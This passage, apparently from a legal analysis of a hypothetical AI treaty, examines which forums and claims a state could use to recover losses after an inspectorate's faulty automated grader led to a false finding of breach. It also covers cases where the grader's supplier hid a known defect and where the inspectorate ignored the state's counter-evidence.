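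If B did not know of the fault, it is probably not responsible for supplying the system. If it did know, A has a better argument than it would under IAEA safeguards, because A and B are parties to the same AI treaty and B must perform that treaty in good faith towards A. Under IAEA safeguards, the main duties are in an agreement between the Agency and one state. Proving what B knew would be difficult while B holds the code and the test records.

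B might object that the ICJ cannot judge its conduct without also judging the inspectorate, which cannot appear before the Court. Greece raised a similar objection about NATO in its dispute with North Macedonia, and the Court rejected it in 2011 because the claim concerned only Greece's own conduct. A would likewise have to limit its claim to what B supplied and what B knew.

#### The supplier hid a known defect

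Suppose a company sells the grader to the inspectorate and certifies that it accepts 3 per cent of wrong answers, although the company's own tests found that it accepted 40 per cent with strong models. The inspectorate may have done nothing wrong if it had no reason to doubt the certificate and still tested the grader with reasonable care. The company will normally have no immunity, so a court can order it to hand over its internal test results.

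The inspectorate has a strong claim against the company. The usual cap on liability would probably not apply. In English law, for example, a company cannot use a contract to escape liability for its own fraud. But the inspectorate can recover only its own losses. Good conduct by the inspectorate may therefore reduce what the company has to pay, because if the inspectorate owes A nothing, it has no €100 million loss to pass on.

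A would then have to sue the company directly. An English claim for deceit normally requires the claimant to have relied on the lie, but here the inspectorate relied on it, not A. German law is more promising because anyone who intentionally harms another in a way that offends good morals must pay compensation, even for purely financial loss. A would have to show that the company at least foresaw and accepted that an innocent state might suffer. An award could be large, but a small testing company could go bankrupt long before paying €100 million.

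#### The inspectorate ignored A's evidence

A week before the vote, A sends the inspectorate 120 of the accepted answers with its biologists' explanation of why each is wrong. The staff run the same grader again, get 274, and do not pass A's evidence to the governing body. The second run has the same fault as the first, so it is not a serious answer to A's objection. A's opportunity to explain also means little if the people who vote never see the explanation.

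On the merits, this is A's best claim. A does not have to prove that the original test was careless, and the causal link is easier to show than in the gloves case. A governing body that had seen 120 wrong answers would have been very unlikely to find a breach, and without that finding most of the sanctions would probably not have followed. A therefore has at least an arguable claim to the €90 million.

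But the dispute is about the finding, which the arbitrators may not review. A could ask a friendly majority in the UN General Assembly to request an advisory opinion on whether the inspectorate had to consider the evidence. A favourable opinion would make it embarrassing to keep the finding and might lead to a settlement. But it would not oblige anyone to pay, so A has its weakest forum in the variant where its claim is strongest.

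A might add that by staying silent after it had the evidence, the inspectorate helped other states break their trade treaties. The International Law Commission accepted that an organization can be responsible for aiding a state's wrongful act, but only if the act would also be wrongful if the organization committed it. The inspectorate is not a party to the trade treaties, so this argument would probably fail.

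### The ignored evidence under a treaty with a court

On the same facts, a better treaty would oblige the inspectorate to substantiate every finding and examine any evidence the accused state submits. If the inspectorate broke either duty, it would have to pay for the actual damage, including losses from sanctions that members imposed because of the finding, less a deduction for anything the accused state did to contribute to that damage. A permanent court would hear the claims and issue binding judgments. If the inspectorate had not paid within six months, its members would owe the money in proportion to their contributions.

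A files its claim the week after the vote. The court finds a breach because the staff never examined the 120 answers, so it does not have to decide how good the grader was. A proves all €10 million of its direct costs but only €60 million of the lost trade, since some customers had been leaving anyway. A had also refused for a month to give inspectors the model's records, so the court deducts 10 per cent and awards €63 million.

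The amount depends heavily on how strict the court is about proof. Safa Nicu Sepahan recovered about 0.65 per cent of its claim against the EU. If A recovered the same share of its losses, it would get €650,000. A treaty could reduce this problem by fixing a sum for each week a false finding stands, which would also be easier to insure.

The new treaty changes much less when an inspector approved the result after a careful check. The finding was substantiated as well as anyone could reasonably expect, so there is no breach and no award. To cover that case, the members would have to accept liability without fault and pay for the roughly one false accusation a year that even an independent second check would not catch.

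At €63 million each, the false accusations that remain after the second check would cost them about €74 million a year. Without that check, 12 false accusations would cost about €740 million. Re-marking all 500 answers after each of the 19 first alarms would cost €950,000, if biologists were paid €100 an hour and spent an hour on each answer.
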